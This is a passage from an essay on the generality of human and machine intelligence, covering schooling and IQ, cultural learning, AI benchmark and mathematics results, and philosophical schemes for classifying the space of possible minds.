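The best estimate of how school affects IQ scores comes from a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people. They used only studies that could separate the effect of school from the tendency of high scorers to stay in school longer. Some of these studies compared people before and after a country raised its school leaving age. Each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on the method.

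That is a large effect, since 15 points separate an average person from someone who outscores five-sixths of the population. However, a 2015 study of 1,091 Scots by Ritchie and other colleagues found that the effect of education was better explained as an improvement in particular skills than as an improvement in g. School may therefore give people many tools for thinking without much changing their ability to learn. The difference can be small in practice, because someone who has learned algebra can learn physics that was previously out of reach.

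### Could culture do most of the work?

Some researchers think that culture explains most of what separates people from other apes. In *United We Improve*, Yong (2013) quotes Henrich as saying that for producing complex tools, "it's better to be social than smart." That would help explain the long standstill in prehistory, which is a problem for Deutsch's view. Clever people also do badly without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't prepare it the way that makes it safe to live on.

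John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues on LessWrong that culture can't replace individual ability in this way, because blind search is hopeless when a design can vary in many dimensions, even for billions of people. A billion people testing one design each can cover every combination of only 30 yes-or-no choices, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ designs. If ten billion people had each tested one every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered less than half of one per cent of them. Culture can store and spread a good design, but first somebody has to be good at guessing which designs are worth trying.

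The arithmetic applies to designs that work only when every choice is right. As with Cosmides and Tooby's trillion sequences of actions, the search becomes short and requires no insight if people can check each choice separately. Natural selection produced the bat's echolocation by keeping small improvements, though it took millions of years. People can do something similar. In 2019 Derex and other colleagues had chains of people adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels became faster over five generations, but the later participants understood the reasons no better than the earlier ones. However, the wheel had only four weights, so this was an easy search.

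Derex and Boyd's totem game tests Wentworth's argument better, because they also had computer programs play it by trying combinations at random. Some programs played alone, and others played in groups of six and shared what they found. The table gives average scores.

| Players | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Programs making random combinations | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

People working alone outscored groups of programs, and almost none of the programs built a totem pole. People narrowed the search from the start. On their first attempt, the 60 people working alone tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations between them. This supports Wentworth. Sharing multiplied people's scores by eight but the programs' scores by only two, which also supports Henrich's view that much of human success depends on learning from others.

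The "lone" players were also American university students who had already learned from their culture that axes cut down trees, so the game exaggerates how much a person could do without culture. Derex and Boyd expect the gap between people and programs to be smaller for building something like a kayak, where it is hard to see why each step matters.

One direct test of the cultural view is to raise another ape among people. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up this way, responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests in a study published in 1993, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Yet the girl went on to learn far more than Kanzi did. Culture can't explain the whole difference, since apes can't absorb most of it. The difference may also come partly from a human talent for social learning, as Herrmann and colleagues' tests of children suggest, and partly from the ability to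 guess well that people showed in the totem game.

Individual ability and the ability to share each increase the other's value, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the difference is cultural. In the totem game, people scored about 3.5 times as high as programs when players worked alone and about 15 times as high when players shared.

### A society of specialists

A society can become more general as its members become more specialised, because they can rely on each other's skills. A surgeon, for example, doesn't need to know how to make a scalpel. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation could explain why some larger societies have more complex tools, since a blacksmith who doesn't have to farm has more time to practise.

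A society can even have knowledge that would take too long for one person to learn. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors, and probably nobody has read all of it. But adding people may help little with tasks that are hard to divide, such as catching a ball or seeing how two distant ideas fit together.

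Chollet considers the gain from groups and external aids incremental and well short of universality. It does fall short of universality, because the mathematical limits on memory and learning apply to a society and its computers as much as to one brain. "Incremental" is also fair relative to the whole space of possible tasks, nearly all of which remain out of reach. But it understates the difference between what one person can build alone, such as Thwaites's toaster, and what many people can build with shared knowledge and tools, such as a 747.

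That difference belongs to societies, but it depends on individuals being able to learn many different roles. Leafcutter ants also divide their labour, and a colony grows far more fungus than any single ant could. But a worker's body size largely determines its job, and a colony can't take up a new kind of work such as fishing. Almost any healthy human baby could grow up to be a blacksmith, a surgeon or a Yandruwandha forager, depending on who raised and taught it.

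## What AI systems show about human strengths and gaps

Apes, birds and bats share ancestors with people, and like people they have to move about, find food and stay alive. AI systems don't share that ancestry or those needs, although recent ones have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. They are the first non-animals whose abilities have been recorded in detail.

### Moravec's observation

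In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could do many things that people find hard, such as playing draughts and taking intelligence tests, but were very bad at things a one-year-old does without effort, such as recognising a cup and reaching for it. He thought this was because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it.

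In a 1998 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared computers to a flood that had already covered the lowlands, and he expected it to reach the peaks within another half-century.

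AI systems have advanced faster in mathematics than in movement and coordination. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. LeCun said in December 2025 that robots still couldn't do what any cat can, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) lists manual dexterity and everyday visual scenes among the things AI systems struggle with.

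Social interaction fits Moravec's order less well. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test, trying to tell machine from person by text conversation, took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Typed conversation is only part of social life, but machines could pass for human in it before they could reliably fold laundry. AI models also write less well than they reason. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) called them "remarkably bad" at writing.

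The data and feedback available to machines may explain this pattern better than how long ago each skill evolved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, observes that reasoning models do well in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics has both, while good prose has plenty of examples but no exact check. Recordings of what hands feel are far scarcer than text. This would explain why some tasks are hard for machines, but Moravec could still be right about why they are easy for people.

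His observation also leaves out many tasks. Adding two and three is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. Nobody has counted how many tasks fit the pattern, so it is safer to treat the observation as a warning that a task that feels easy can still be very complicated.

Some of the best evidence that much of the human brain's power is tied to particular kinds of task comes from comparing vision with arithmetic. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of one human retina. Someone doing sums with a pencil manages perhaps one step a second. People can't divert any of the power they use for seeing to long division, as they could if the brain were a completely general machine.

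### Bad at chess, but able to invent it

LeCun said of human chess, "We suck", a judgment that became possible only when people could compare their play with that of machines. Before that, nobody knew how far the best human players were from good chess. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that even Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, may not play optimally, because he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis was amazed that people had invented chess at all.

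LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because LeCun's claim is about how well people do a single task and Hassabis's is about the range of tasks they can learn. A person can be a poor chess player by a machine's standard and still be able to learn chess, law and the violin.

The argument from people's weakness at chess and the argument from their invention of it both prove less than intended. Playing chess badly would count against people having a wide range of abilities only if they also did badly at most other things. The invention of chess, which Hassabis cites as evidence of a wide range, took many people about a thousand years, and the queen got its modern move only in the late fifteenth century. Players also kept the rules that suited them, so we should expect the game to suit human minds. A child who learns the rules in an afternoon would be a better example for Hassabis.

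Machines also show that people are bad at only part of chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who can't have examined more than a few. Deep Blue won the match by only 3½ points to 2½, so Kasparov must have been extremely good at choosing which moves to think about. People also need less practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017, played 44 million games against itself in training. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero became far more skilled, but the number of games needed is one measure of learning ability, and by that measure people did better.

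### What a program saw in the eye

Some machines do things that people had not thought of trying. Yampolskiy considers it impossible for people without computers to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Eye doctors, who look at such photographs every day, had not known that men's and women's retinas looked different. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a program that, given photographs of one man's retina and one woman's, could tell which was which 97 per cent of the time.

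People can learn to tell men's retinas from women's in photographs. In 2023 Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues trained a similar network and studied which parts of the photographs affected its answers. From this they made 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ, and five held up on new photographs. In men, for instance, the blood vessels were longer on average and had more branches. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did much better after it.

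So at least one of Yampolskiy's impossible tasks was possible for humans, but nobody had noticed it. This is still a gap in human intelligence, because the doctors had all the information in front of them for their whole careers and needed a machine to find it.

Humans also fall short of AI systems on tasks that require taking in a lot of text. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, can often identify the author of a text. When its stated confidence is at least 25 per cent, it is right 87 per cent of the time. A keen reader can do this for a few favourite novelists, but limits of reading speed and memory, rather than of understanding, prevent anyone from doing it for thousands of writers.

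### Games without instructions

People might still be better than machines at learning something new, even if machines know more and calculate faster. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, tests this. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a square. There are no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then win a series of increasingly hard levels. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

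Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players. On this basis, the Foundation says that people can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person solved them all.

The Foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. Later levels count for more. In March 2026 the best result among four leading models was 0.5 per cent, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions, so any level it completes earns about 4 per cent or more. The models must therefore have failed nearly every level after the easy first ones. Those failures are the main reason for the low scores, though squaring also makes inefficient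 play look worse than it is.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable completed every level, that score would mean it used about an eighth more actions than the human standard, since 1/√0.79 is about 1.125. The standard is demanding because it is the median performance among only those people who completed the level, so an ordinary visitor to the testing centre could easily score lower than Fable.

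Astra also scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but that score is harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier case in which Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had built around it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software. The Foundation worries that scores achieved with such software can reflect the cleverness of the people who wrote it.

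The rise may also be due to practice. The Foundation suspects that companies had, deliberately or not, trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' number codes for colours without being told them. Models may also have been trained on games like the new ones, although the games used for scoring are secret and differ from the public samples. But many of the human players will also have had practice from growing up with video games.

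The test also suited people, because its designers relied only on Core Knowledge, the source of Chollet's list of human priors. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on an earlier competition, says that children typically have this knowledge before age four. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which describes a program for solving the older puzzles, says the purpose is to compare people and machines more fairly by depending less on what each has learned. This stops a model from winning by knowing more facts, but it also means that every game obeys assumptions people have held since infancy. Dubey and colleagues found that people play much more slowly when a game breaks such assumptions.

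Machines came close to a good human standard on games designed around human strengths, which casts serious doubt on the claim that only people learn new tasks quickly. But the games included only the kind of novelty people cope with best, so they give little support to the claim that people learn any new task quickly. The Foundation wrote in the spring that human reasoning, unlike a machine's, isn't bound by knowledge of a subject. It overlooked Wason's card problem, which most people get wrong in its abstract form but solve when it is about who may drink beer.

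Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for how much experience a learner started with, but the score counts only actions within the game. It excludes everything a model read in training and how long it reasons between moves. If these were counted, a child might still be a more efficient learner than the model.

### Strange intelligence

Fable can outdo most people at an unfamiliar game and still write dull stories. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind a strange intelligence, one whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. A familiar intelligence resembles ours, outwardly by acting as we do or inwardly by working in the same way. They admit that these terms are centred on humans, but think it better to be open about this than to present human abilities as a neutral standard.

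They use the idea to argue against what they call the linear model, which places every mind on one scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Placing minds on such a scale requires weighting every type of cognitive work, and different but equally reasonable weights would give a different order. They also doubt that such a scale would measure any single thing. Seeing, grasping, following speech and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but in their view nothing unites them except our decision to add them together.

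Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares had the same difficulty when they tried to define "general". Some comparisons are still possible. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task under discussion, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They rule out only a precise answer in close cases, such as comparing a person with a 2026 language model.

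Their appeal to psychology is weaker. They follow Gardner in holding that different mental abilities correlate poorly, which is inconsistent with the test scores of people and language models. Their argument about comparing different kinds of mind is stronger. A high IQ score is a fair sign that a person can also plan a journey or run a household. It is a much weaker sign of such abilities in a language model, which has a different history and may have seen thousands of similar puzzles.

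One bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Image classifiers have confused strawberries with toy poodles, and researchers can fool them by changing a picture in ways no person would notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were often responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. People make strange errors too, such as seeing two equal lines as different lengths in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The same reasoning applies to LeCun's point about chess, because playing it poorly is a failure at one task and by itself is weak evidence about how wide human abilities are.

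### Judging machines as we judge people

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. They assume that humans have general intelligence and ask what evidence we accept for it in a person. Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad or doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve and nobody requires before calling a person intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that language models have already reached the first two.

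Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of their evidence, including the Turing test result, gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and correct answers to PhD exam questions. Since they wrote, machines have produced results that would count as major discoveries if a mathematician had made them, so the third level is now within reach too.

The same test can be better evidence about one kind of mind than another, so holding humans and machines to the same standard may not be fair. When a student passes a physics exam, we assume she can also follow a recipe and notice that a friend is upset, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can do those things too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume this about a machine. Chen and colleagues could reply that language models can now do so many things that little is left to assume.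 That is a good reply for work done in text, but not for manual work.

Their argument is also conditional on humans being general. If they are, so are these machines. LeCun can accept that and conclude that neither is. The argument can't show that human intelligence is general-purpose, because it assumes it. It does show that anyone who calls people general because they can learn medicine, law and algebra will find it hard not to call machines general when they do well in all three.

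### Following what a machine found

Machines have also made it possible to test whether people can understand ideas they did not find themselves, which philosophers could previously only argue about. A case from November 2026 is encouraging. Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest network is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to know whether a method without random choices could always find it in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the problem. The best method known came extremely close to linear time. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent about two years on the question.

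Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that does it. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. Simplifying an argument requires understanding it fairly well, so they had understood an idea that nobody in their field had thought of.

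Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* calls the central insight elegant but says people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. Another AI proof settled a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but four other researchers had already written an exposition of it.

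Some results are much harder to understand. In October OpenAI released 372 at once, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked towards for most of her career. She couldn't read it without help from an AI model, partly because it was so badly written and partly because it relied on a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She asked Astra to state some of the main claims properly, and it put them together from pieces scattered across the paper. She also thought there was a lot to learn from the proof.

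Length is a separate obstacle. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Within about a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same rate. The proof had been long mainly because it was a first attempt. But a machine did the simplifying, and a person could read every line without seeing why the theorem is true.

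The blog post *Even more on AI and math* points out that a proof serves both to establish that a statement is correct and to give people insight into why. For most of history, the best way to establish correctness was to provide that insight. A computer can now establish correctness without it, and there may not be enough mathematicians to explain every new proof. That would be a shortage of time, and wouldn't suggest that any of the ideas are beyond human understanding.

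These cases therefore favour Deutsch over McGinn, but only a little. The models learned mathematics from human papers, so it would be surprising if they used concepts that no human could form. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof that continues from one of his own papers and uses techniques that specialists in other areas probably already know, though he found the accompanying account of its reasoning opaque. Aaronson recognised diagonalization, the method behind Putnam's argument about learning machines, in two other AI proofs a day after they came out. Understanding is also easiest to pass on in mathematics, because every proof breaks down into small steps. A machine that had developed its own mathematics without reading ours would be a much harder test of Deutsch's view.

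## Classifying minds by how they are built

A machine that worked out its own mathematics without reading ours would be one of many possible minds that, as far as anyone knows, don't exist. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018) describes a space that contains the minds on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI anyone might build. Researchers have tried to sort these minds by what they can do and by how they work.

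Two minds can do the same thing in different ways. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, imagines a child who watches a weaverbird and copies its nest step by step. The two might look the same on film, but Dennett thinks the bird follows a set of special-purpose routines, each with only the information it needs. Such routines work well until something unusual happens. Beavers, for example, hate the sound of running water and try to stop it. When Lars Wilsson played them recordings of the sound, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

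### Sloman's many boundaries

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. In a 1984 paper quoted by Ball (2022), Sloman pointed out that adults' minds differ from infants', and people's from those of chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Even two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. He wanted researchers to stop looking for one major boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. He wrote that the space "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", and that it has many boundaries and many extremes, one of which is the thermostat.

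*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists 15 of the properties Sloman used to divide the space of possible minds. Some minds represent the world only with quantities, as a thermostat represents temperature, while others use structures such as sentences. Some do one thing at a time, and others do many at once. Minds also differ in whether they can take on new instructions, reason logically, model other minds, put off a goal or change a plan halfway through. Some have motives about their own motives, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes.

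Most of these properties are either present or absent, which is why Sloman expected boundaries. Making a thermostat more accurate, for example, never gives it a plan. Fourteen of the 15 properties are two-way choices, which allow at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. Some of these are impossible, since a mind that never makes plans can't change its plans. Nobody has worked out how many are possible, or which of them any real mind has.

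In later work, Sloman added a second space of "niches", the sets of requirements a mind might have to meet. A design that suits one niche may do badly in another, so comparing two designs usually reveals trade-offs rather than showing that one is simply better. A nutcracker's memory is excellent for finding buried seeds but of little use for learning colours. Sloman's approach is good at preventing crude comparisons, but it is more a research programme than a finished classification. Ball judged in 2022 that the mapping had scarcely begun.

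### Four ways to find out what works

Dennett's own classification is much simpler, because it sorts creatures by how they find out which behaviour works. He calls it the Tower of Generate-and-Test. On every floor, one process generates possibilities and another removes the bad ones.

Darwinian creatures, at the lowest level, can't learn. They adapt only through mutation and natural selection, according to the summary of the scheme in *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025). When a patient takes an antibiotic, for example, most of the bacteria die, and any that happen to carry a protective mutation survive and multiply.

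Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions during their lives and repeat those that bring a reward. Kerr (2006) gives the example of pigeons that learn to press a bar for food. The pigeons that learned to switch keys in the Monty Hall problem learned the same way. Learning by trial and error is much faster than waiting for a mutation, but an early mistake can be fatal.

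Popperian creatures reject some bad actions before trying them. As the philosopher Karl Popper put it, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Some jumping spiders seem to do this. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders of the genus *Portia* look from a perch at two walkways, only one of which led to prey. The spiders usually chose the right one, even though they first had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. Dennett argues that a creature can reject actions in advance only if something inside it carries a lot of information about its surroundings.

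Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have designed, including words. They are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more intelligent. A tailor benefits from the thought that went into scissors without having to reinvent them. Someone who is told the answer to the Monty Hall problem benefits in the same way.

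The creatures on each floor of the tower are a subset of those on the floor below, so people belong to all four kinds. We still learn some things, such as riding a bicycle, by trial and error. The tower therefore partly ranks creatures by the range of problems they can handle. A Darwinian creature can cope only with problems like those its ancestors survived, while a Gregorian creature can use solutions to problems that neither it nor its ancestors ever faced.

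Dennett calls the scheme "outrageously oversimplified", and some animals are hard to place in it. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks in some communities but not in others, which suggests that they learn the technique from one another, as Gregorian creatures would. Dennett also said little at first about how creatures on one floor could have evolved from those below. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2019) admitted that he had "skimped" on this and offered only a sketch.

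For machines, the floors don't even have to come in the same order. Deep Blue tested millions of moves internally before making one, so within chess it was a Popperian creature. But it wasn't a Skinnerian one, because it learned nothing from the games it played and its engineers had to adjust it between games. Natural selection may have had to build each floor on the one below, but engineers can start at any floor, so the tower works better as a rough history of animal minds than as a classification of possible minds.

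### Kelly's lists and Bostrom's superintelligences

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, listed 29 possible minds in 2007. They include a human mind that runs very fast, a mind that can read and change its own code, and a very slow mind spread over a great distance. The list also includes hive minds, minds that need a protector while they develop, and "guardian angels" that can improve one person's thinking but are useless to anyone else. He published a shorter list in his book *The Inevitable* (2016).

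The lists show how many kinds of mind people tend to overlook, but they are poor classifications because the categories overlap and some are probably empty. A single mind could be a hive, live forever and have access to its own code. One of Kelly's categories is a mind that communicates faster than light, which physics appears to rule out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a tidier scheme based on bodies, which Yampolskiy also reproduces. In his scheme, a mind may control one body, several, or a changing number, or it may have no body in the usual sense. Goertzel also includes the "mindplex", a group of collaborating minds that is itself a mind.

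In a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly wrote that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares such a mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. The trade-offs are real, but a Swiss Army knife is about as general-purpose as a knife can be, so the comparison weakens his argument.

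In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only minds that greatly exceed ours and divided them into three forms by the source of their advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do four years of doctoral work in three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also much cleverer, in roughly the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

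These forms suit different work. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in a long calculation. A collective does best when it can divide a problem into parts. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence might solve problems that neither of the others could solve directly, but argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether quality is really separate from speed. If Deutsch is right, a fast enough human mind with enough storage could understand anything that a quality superintelligence could, but McGinn's view implies that it might not. Bostrom's categories name the two possibilities but aren't evidence for either.

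### Numbering the minds

Yampolskiy argues that if a computer could simulate any mind, then we can treat every mind as a program. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, which we can read as a whole number, so every mind has its own number. It follows that minds are countable, meaning that someone could in principle put them all in one endless list.

The list would be endless. We can copy a mind whose favourite number is 7 and change the copy's favourite number to 8. If we count the copy as a new mind, we can keep making new minds this way forever. Yampolskiy gets the same result by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a program, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

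Yampolskiy also describes a way to generate the list by going through the whole numbers in order and checking whether each one encodes a mind. But no program can do this checking reliably. In 1953, Henry Rice published a proof that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property concerning what it does. Yampolskiy suggests setting a time limit for each check, which would make the procedure possible but would miss any mind that took longer than that to identify.

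We would learn very little from the list about which minds are alike. Changing one digit of a program can stop it from working, so neighbours on the list may have nothing in common. Two programs that behave identically may also be far apart, because programmers can write the same procedure in many ways. Similarly, converting each book's text into a number would give every book its own place, but a novel's French translation would probably be nowhere near the original.

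Yampolskiy also infers that people could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is true if full understanding requires a separate mental state for every state of the other mind, but ordinary understanding doesn't require that. Anyone who can add 1 to a binary number understands how a counter with 10¹⁶ binary digits would work, even though it would have more possible states than the imaginary brain of 10¹⁵ bits considered earlier.

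### A small dot on a large map

Yudkowsky describes a map of minds on which "a tiny little circle" contains all humans. A slightly larger circle contains all life on Earth, and the rest of the map is for other minds. The map lies within a larger space of processes that produce complicated, effective designs. Evolution belongs in that larger space but outside the map, since it produced the eye without having a mind.

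Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* begins with ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Evolution rarely changes a part once many others depend on it, so living things share much of their design. An AI need not share any of it, and Yudkowsky thinks two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

Oak trees also have ATP synthase, so sharing it shows that life on Earth has a common construction, but not that its minds are alike. Yudkowsky has a better argument for similarity among human minds. If a new mental ability needed six genes, each present independently in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection could hardly favour the ability. Complicated mental machinery should therefore be almost the same in everyone, although people can differ in how well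 it works.

His other argument is that about 2^1,000,000,000,000 designs take up to a trillion bits to describe, so a claim about all minds has that many chances to be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt claims that every intelligent machine would be kind, for example, or would want to survive. But like LeCun's count of functions, this count includes an enormous number of things nobody cares about. Most of the designs aren't minds at all, and many of the rest may differ only trivially, like Yampolskiy's minds with different favourite numbers.

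"Tiny" also has no definite meaning on a map without some way of measuring area. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are a negligible share of an infinite list, but a trillion AIs would be too, even if each worked on a different principle. We can't tell from the number of possible designs which ones people will build. Today's language models learned from human writing, so they use language much more like we do than a randomly chosen design would.

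Two minds can be far apart on the map in several ways. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that a machine may have greater abilities than people, or different goals, and still be describable in human terms. It also considers the stranger possibility of a mind organised around distinctions that people can't make. Yudkowsky's picture is consistent with all of these.

Where a mind lies among possible designs is separate from how many tasks it can learn. A universal Turing machine, for example, is a single point in the space of machines, but it can run every program. Kelly writes that human intelligence would sit in a corner of the space of possible minds, as though that made it narrow, but how much of that space humans occupy matters less than it seems to whether their intelligence is general-purpose.

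### Maps with axes

Biologists have a more careful way to map things that might exist, using a diagram called a morphospace. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup programmed a computer to draw coiled shells from a few numbers, such as how fast the coil widens and how far it moves along its axis with each turn. By varying the numbers, he could draw shells like those of snails, clams and nautiluses, and many that no animal has. When he mapped the shells by these numbers, real ones filled only a small part of the diagram.

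*The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) explains that some morphospaces rely on measurements and others only on relative position. Its own morphospace is relative, and compares bacteria, bees and people with systems such as Siri by how complex their self-maintenance, thinking and social life are. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposed three more relative spaces, with different axes.

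The first is for minds without neurons. Its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity, which roughly mean how elaborately a body is organised, how complicated its decisions are, and how much it has to develop to reach its final form. It contains bacteria, amoebas, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small moving clumps that researchers build from frog cells.

The slime mould *Physarum* is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. In a maze with food at both ends, it withdraws from the dead ends and leaves a tube along the shortest route. Solé and colleagues explain this with the physics of flow. If a tube has length *L* and conductivity *D*, and carries a flow *Q*, the energy lost across the network is

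½ Σ (*L*/*D*) *Q*².

Suppose two tubes of lengths 1 and 2 connect the food, each with a conductivity of 1, and the total flow is 3. The energy loss, in arbitrary units, would be 4.5 if all the flow went through the short tube and 3.375 if it split equally. The loss is lowest, at 3, when the short tube carries 2 and the long one carries 1. Tubes that carry more flow then grow thicker, which raises their conductivity, so the short tube takes an ever larger share and the long one eventually withers. Because the mould never compares the two routes, Solé and colleagues credit the solution to the mould and the maze together and call the pair a hybrid.

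They include the roundworm *C. elegans* to mark the edge of this space, because it does have neurons. It has 302 of them, and its roughly one thousand cells develop from an egg in an almost fixed sequence, so it should rank above the slime mould on development and probably on computation. Spatial complexity is harder to judge. The worm has distinct organs but a fixed body plan, while the mould can rearrange its network to fit any maze, so the ranking depends on which of these one counts as more complex.

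The second space contains artificial agents and animals with brains. Its axes are computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between agents, and agency. Ant colonies rank high on interaction although each ant is fairly simple. Honeybees learn more as individuals and rank higher on agency. Artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low, and a large gap separates them from living things.

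Agency here means how much a system's choices affect whether it continues to exist. If π is how the system chooses actions and *J* is its expected distance from death or breakdown, summed over time, then agency is |∂*J*/∂π|, or how much *J* changes when π does. A mouse running from a cat has high agency, while a chess program has low agency because it will continue to exist however it plays.

By this definition, part of the gap exists because people can pause, copy and restart machines, which is a real difference in construction. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that someone could suspend a language model between two words for any length of time without changing what it writes next, while nobody can pause a cook whose pan is boiling over. But the definition also makes agency depend on circumstances. A patient in intensive care, whose survival depends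 on doctors, would have less agency than the mouse. And if a company withdraws models that its customers dislike, a model's choices do affect how long it lasts.

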